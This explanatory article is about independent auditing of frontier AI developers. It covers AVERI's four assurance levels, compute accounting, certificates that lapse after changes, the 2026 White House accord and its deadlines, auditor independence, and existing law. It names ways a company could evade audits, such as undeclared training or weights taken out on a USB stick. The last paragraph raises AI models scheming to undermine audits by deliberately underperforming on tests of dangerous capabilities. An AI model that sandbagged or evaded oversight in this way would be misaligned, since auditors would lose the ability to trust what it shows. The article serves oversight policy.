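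| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything, including buildings at short notice | Hardware attestation; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Tamper-evident logs from all the company's infrastructure |

AVERI estimates that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. It calls these estimates very uncertain.

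A level 1 conclusion resembles an accountant's limited assurance. The auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of tests, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor runs its own tests but accepts the company's account of how it trained the model and how it approves releases. It could therefore notice that a promised safety document doesn't exist, but not that staff ignore a document that does. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likens this level to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. AVERI accepts that some professions would not call it an audit.

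At level 2 the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. If the developer reports that its model failed 97% of a set of hacking tasks, the auditor can rerun a sample of those tasks. The auditor can also follow one release through the company's records to see whether anyone skipped a required approval. These checks should expose carelessness and selectively reported results. But the auditor assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. For example, a sample of training logs would not reveal a training run missing from the list of runs.

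Level 3 addresses that gap by accounting for the company's computing power:

unexplained computing = total capacity − declared training − declared services − idle time

Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the records account for 69 million, the remaining 3 million might be a bookkeeping error, or a month of undeclared training on about 4,200 chips. This calculation is a completeness test like the one on the bank's log, and its accuracy depends on the auditor's count of the chips. It also works only for activities that use a lot of computing. Someone can switch off a safety filter or carry the weights out on a USB stick without affecting the total. AVERI therefore also suggests paying rewards to employees who report omissions.

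Level 4 is for people who expect the company to cheat. AVERI intends it for uses such as checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Auditors would destroy some chips to look for tampering. These physical checks are essential because a tamper-evident log can be false from the start, as the Hearsay experiment showed. Even a level 4 auditor could miss a method of evasion that nobody had thought of.

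AVERI recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This is modest, because neither level would reliably catch deliberate concealment. It is also realistic, because AVERI considers level 3 at least very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible.

Giving auditors deeper access increases the risk that they leak the model's weights or the company's security plans. Protected hardware may help by letting an auditor test a model without copying it, while hiding the test questions from the company. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

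### Conclusions that lapse

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years. Under AVERI's proposal, an audit's conclusion would hold only while the conditions behind it held. The certificate would list the model version, the safety settings, how customers access the model, and which changes require another review. After such a change, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower assurance level until the auditor had reviewed the change.

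Suppose the auditor approves the chatbot in April, when its filter blocks any request with a risk score above 0.6. In June, engineers raise the limit to 0.8 for business customers. The April approval would no longer cover those customers, even though they use the same model.

Different parts of the company would need checks at different intervals. An auditor might review management and security once or twice a year, and look at a training run or a release when it happens. Filters and other settings can change at any moment, so AVERI wants software to monitor them continuously.

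It is hard to decide which changes to a system should cancel its certificate. Accountants have long experience of judging whether an error in a company's accounts is large enough to matter, but AI auditors have no agreed way to judge whether a change is. A developer that adjusts its filters weekly would almost never have a valid certificate if every adjustment cancelled it, but if only a new model did, the change in June would not affect the certificate.

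An auditor also has to learn of the change. AVERI expects companies to announce changes in advance, so the auditor depends on the company unless it has an independent check. Outsiders may be able to detect altered weights by running statistical tests on a model's answers, but little research exists on whether such tests could detect new instructions or filters. For the June change, the auditor would probably need the developer's record of its settings, and would then have to check whether it was complete.

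### What the six companies promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The document, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

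1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
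4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start, and the text acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, was more favourable. Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation,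 though one with questions still to answer.

The accord does not define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, also include no rule on which records the auditor may see or how much evidence a conclusion requires.

Even so, the task in the third layer is demanding. To assess whether controls are working, an auditor has to examine operating effectiveness. This calls for at least level 2, because a level 1 auditor cannot tell whether staff follow the company's written procedures. A company could still hire a firm for three weeks of tests from outside and announce that it had kept its promise.

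Auditors would need evidence from outside the company's AI teams to check some controls. Suppose a developer states that none of its models entered an outside system without permission between January and March. The models' own logs could not support that statement, for the same reason that an agent's log could not support the claim about emails. The auditor would want records of all traffic leaving the test environments, kept by a system that neither the models nor their operators can alter.

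### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
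| Publish a plan and timetable for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The list names SpaceX in place of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. These commitments are voluntary too, and the auditors have no deadline.

Under the accountants' rules, an auditor should accept an engagement only if suitable criteria exist, but the companies may hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards have to be in place. Those standards are also internal, so each company may have its own. Even if an auditor properly reported that a company met its standards, readers would need to see them to judge how demanding they were.

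The board committees will have little to review at first. A committee that meets on 31 January could have as little as a month of outside work to review, about as long as the shortest level 1 audits take. By then, an auditor could have examined how the company designed its controls, as in a SOC 2 Type 1 report, but it takes longer to show that the controls worked over a period. If a company puts its standards into effect on 31 January, the first six months of evidence will be complete at the end of July 2027.

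The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September, the auditor was to assess the controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies will now "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". A firm that monitors models every day is operating one of the controls, so someone else would have to judge how well it does this.

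### Who is fit to be the auditor

The sharpest public criticism of the accord has come from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments that differ greatly in rigour, and that customers might mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosed conflicts of interest and independent review of the auditors' work. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also called for rules. The summary of Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) states that a credible market would prevent careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

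Both firms would benefit from such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as a note above Desai's article discloses, and an accreditation requirement would keep some competitors out. Desai also praises a new package that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, and Schellman audits against AIUC-1.

The argument is sound despite that interest. Two "independent assessments" can differ widely under AVERI's levels, since one might take three weeks and the other several years. Desai also concedes, though it does not favour accounting firms, that experience of auditing controls does not qualify anyone to judge how a model behaves. Specialists in testing models may know little about auditing a company. AVERI proposes a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit and brings in specialists, for example in biosecurity.

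Some of the missing rules already exist in draft or in neighbouring fields. AEF-1, a standard from a group of AI evaluators, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, and under it their pay may not depend on the results. AVERI would go further:

- Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. This rules out many experts, because people who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them.
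- No single client should provide too much of an audit firm's income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, which would be difficult for a specialist firm when there are so few frontier developers.
- If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding. This would remove the advantage that a company can gain from an undecidable claim.
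- From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company should pay.

The last of these responds to the familiar problem that an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. AVERI wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. Six companies have instead agreed to hire auditors of their own choosing by that date.

The companies' closest reply is that they will write the standards themselves. Under the accord, they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also plan a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are very complex and that it is hard for outsiders to "get into" them.

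Developers know their models best, so a standards body that excluded them would probably write poor tests. But if they founded and controlled the body, they would be deciding how strictly auditors should examine them. AVERI prefers a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, the regulator for auditors of US listed companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and the audit industries.

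### What the law already requires

The accord's signatories also face legal duties. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be closer to the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models.

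| Rules | Documents | Monitoring and incidents | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A public safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents reported to the state within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No audit; large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| RAISE Act | A public safety framework | Safety incidents reported to the state within 72 hours | No audit |
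| EU code | A safety framework and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office | Monitoring after release; serious incidents reported | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions |

Fortune notes that some people read the AI Act and the code as implying that independent auditors are needed. The code partly supports that reading, because its signatories agree to use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they search for an evaluator and cannot find one. But an evaluator who tests one model does not have to examine the rest of the company, so this duty is closer to level 1 than to a company-wide audit.

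The American laws could help the accord's auditors in a different way. While common standards are missing, an auditor could use a developer's published framework as criteria, since it sets out what the developer has promised to do. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. The weakness is that each developer writes its own framework and can make its promises vague enough to keep easily.

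The effect of these laws will depend largely on how officials apply them. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### How the forecasts have held up

In January 2026, AVERI judged that level 1 audits were already possible. It expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

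The forecast for level 2 looks optimistic. The techniques may exist, but in November Desai was still asking for clear expectations about methods and qualifications, and in December the six companies were still promising to hire auditors.

Level 3 is unlikely to arrive in early 2027, because researchers still have no practical way to prove how a large model was trained from start to finish, including its reinforcement learning. Level 4 looks further off, since Ansari estimates that AI services with hardware attestation will not arrive until 2028 or 2029. A developer could attest its own machines sooner, but a level 4 auditor would need the attestation to cover every system that affects the company's risk.

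Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI models are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. AVERI's plan depended partly on its January estimate that AI systems were at least a few months away from scheming well enough to undermine an audit, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. The companies' new auditors will begin work about a year after that estimate. A model that can hide its abilities would make a level 1 audit, which depends on such tests, much less reliable.
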